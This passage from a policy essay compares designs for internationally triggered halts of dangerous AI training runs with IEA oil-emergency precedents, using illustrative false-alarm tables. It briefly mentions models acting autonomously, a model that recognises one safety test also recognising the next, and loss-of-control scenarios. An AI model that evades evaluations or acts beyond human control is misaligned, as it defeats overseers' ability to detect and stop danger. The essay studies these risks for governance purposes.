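But nobody can measure safety the way they can count delivered barrels. A report on a dangerous model may leave the model unchanged, and a filter against misuse does little if the danger is that the model acts on its own. The inference therefore holds in a more specific form. A halt rule should say which alternatives count, what they must achieve and by what date, and require a halt if they fail. The IEA's members never set such a date for oil sharing.

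### Why false alarms create pressure for a veto

Even honest inspectors will sometimes stop a harmless run. Suppose regulators flag 1,000 training runs for review and 5 percent are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous runs but also raises an alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
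| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30 percent. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless runs are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

When a company receives an alarm, its government can therefore say, correctly, that the alarm is probably false. After several needless halts, other governments will agree and want the power to review each case. Suppose they get that power and use it well, lifting 80 of the 95 needless halts but also 8 of the 40 justified ones.

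The next table compares this veto with three other rules. A needless halt counts as a loss of 1, a justified halt as 0, and a dangerous run that isn't halted as an assumed 5 or 100.

| Rule | Needless halts | Dangerous runs that continue | Total cost at 5 each | Total cost at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 50 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Halt after every alarm | 95 | 10 | 145 | 1,095 |
| Halt after every alarm, with a veto | 15 | 18 | **105** | 1,815 |
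| Halt all 1,000 runs | 950 | 0 | 950 | **950** |

If a dangerous run does 5 times as much harm as a needless halt, the veto is the best rule. It avoids 80 needless halts but lets 8 more dangerous runs continue, so it does less total harm as long as a dangerous run is less than 10 times as harmful as a needless halt. Governments that think they can recover from a mistake can reasonably ask for a veto.

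The answer changes if a miss is irreversible. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless halt, the veto is much worse than an automatic halt, which is itself worse than stopping every run. The 10 dangerous runs that the test misses do more harm than all the needless halts together. Above a ratio of about 85, the sensible rule is to hold every flagged run until the developer shows that it is safe or someone builds a better test. If a single miss could end in human extinction, no realistic number of needless halts would be as bad.

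These numbers are invented, and the argument is weakened because people who disagree about the danger will put different values in the last column. IEA members could roughly agree on what a barrel was worth. With AI, a government that doubts the catastrophe will use 5 and demand a veto, while one that fears it will use 100 and refuse to grant one.

### Three designs compared

Negotiators could combine the parts of a trigger in three main ways.

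| Design | What happens after an alarm | If governments cannot agree | Closest oil precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | The run stops, and a supermajority can lift the halt | The halt continues | The sharing system |
| Automatic meeting | Governments must meet and are free to decide | The run continues | The 1981 and 1984 procedures |
| Graduated steps | A short hold and more tests start at once, and a long halt needs a vote | The run resumes after the hold | Emergency surveys first, larger measures later |

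The automatic halt gives the most protection once it starts, but it also gives everyone involved the most reason to prevent the alarm from being raised. Judging by the false-alarm figures, its early record could be embarrassing. It suits dangers that governments cannot undo, provided the finding that triggers it does not depend on the developer or on officials whom the developer's government can pressure.

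A trigger that automatically calls a meeting is the easiest kind to accept and has the best record in oil. But IEA members were deciding whether to add oil to the market, and a delay left their situation roughly unchanged. An AI training run would continue while governments talked. If the talks lasted nearly four months, as those over Libya did in 2011, the developer might finish the model before governments decided.

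Graduated steps are meant to avoid both problems. The first automatic step in the IEA's treaty was already large, and nobody ever took it, whereas the agency readily started its emergency surveys in both 1979 and 1990. Similarly, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points such as a given amount of computing or number of users. These evaluations are a small burden on developers, so there is less reason to fight over whether one is due.

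Suppose that, in the earlier example, each alarm led to a two-week hold and a second test instead of a 26-week full halt. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones. Governments would then vote only on the confirmed alarms, about three-quarters of which would be real. The 95 needless holds would total 190 weeks, about as long as seven full halts.

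Assuming that the tests make independent mistakes is optimistic, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. The second test also clears 8 dangerous runs, as many as the veto did. For an irreversible danger, the hold should therefore continue until the developer has shown that the run is safe. The developer's government will notice that this turns the small first step into an automatic halt.

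Graduated steps seem the best starting point for dangers that give some warning and allow some recovery. Their weakness is that governments may never vote for the large step, and the oil record suggests they probably won't. The first step should therefore at least stop the training run while governments talk.

All three designs also need a way to end the halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a cap on computing that rises once a certain condition is met. A clear condition for ending a halt makes it easier to accept, but it requires another finding that the condition has been met, and this time the developers will want the finding made quickly.

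### Does case-by-case decision suit AI?

The case for leaving the decision to governments is stronger than the unused trigger suggests. IEA members agreed quickly in 2022 and 2026, and they could respond to problems that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. AI changes faster than oil markets do, so a rule written in 2026 could easily stop the wrong model in 2028.

Wilkinson and colleagues also think a crisis could make cooperation on AI possible. In their account, the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 succeeded because the harm was symmetric, institutions already existed, the problem was clear and authority was concentrated. COVID-19 was also large and urgent, but these conditions were missing, and governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

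The oil crisis of 2026 met most of the conditions. Prices rose for every member, the IEA already existed, and governments had stocks they could sell. An AI halt may meet none of them. It takes away the leader's advantage, and the others may gain from that. Experts may disagree about whether the danger exists. No government holds a reserve it can release to make the halt less painful.

The nearest equivalent to oil stocks would be an "off switch" for AI development, such as the "Compute Pause Button" that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes for training runs above a set limit. In a small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated. These preliminary ratings suggest that governments could improvise little of their response.

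Wilkinson and colleagues likewise recommend drafting treaties before a crisis. Their example is an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, which was ready years before countries agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. They concede that using such a draft would still depend on political will. They also want governments to have domestic emergency powers with preset trigger conditions, so that using those powers does not depend on discretion alone.

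Some of that will may exist. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But it also argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and the fact that people want slower progress does not mean they would accept a halt that a rival might ignore.

Fast agreement also does not prove that a response is sufficient. In April 2026, a month after the record stock release, sixteen energy security experts wrote to Birol to ask for stronger action, according to Oil Change International's *Security experts urge IEA to step up energy crisis response* (2026). Oil importers could keep adjusting as the crisis went on, and they did so again in October. Governments could also adjust their response to an AI failure that visibly disrupted banks in many countries at once and that they all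 wanted to stop. Later adjustments would help little if a training run looked like a success to its host country until the harm was irreversible.
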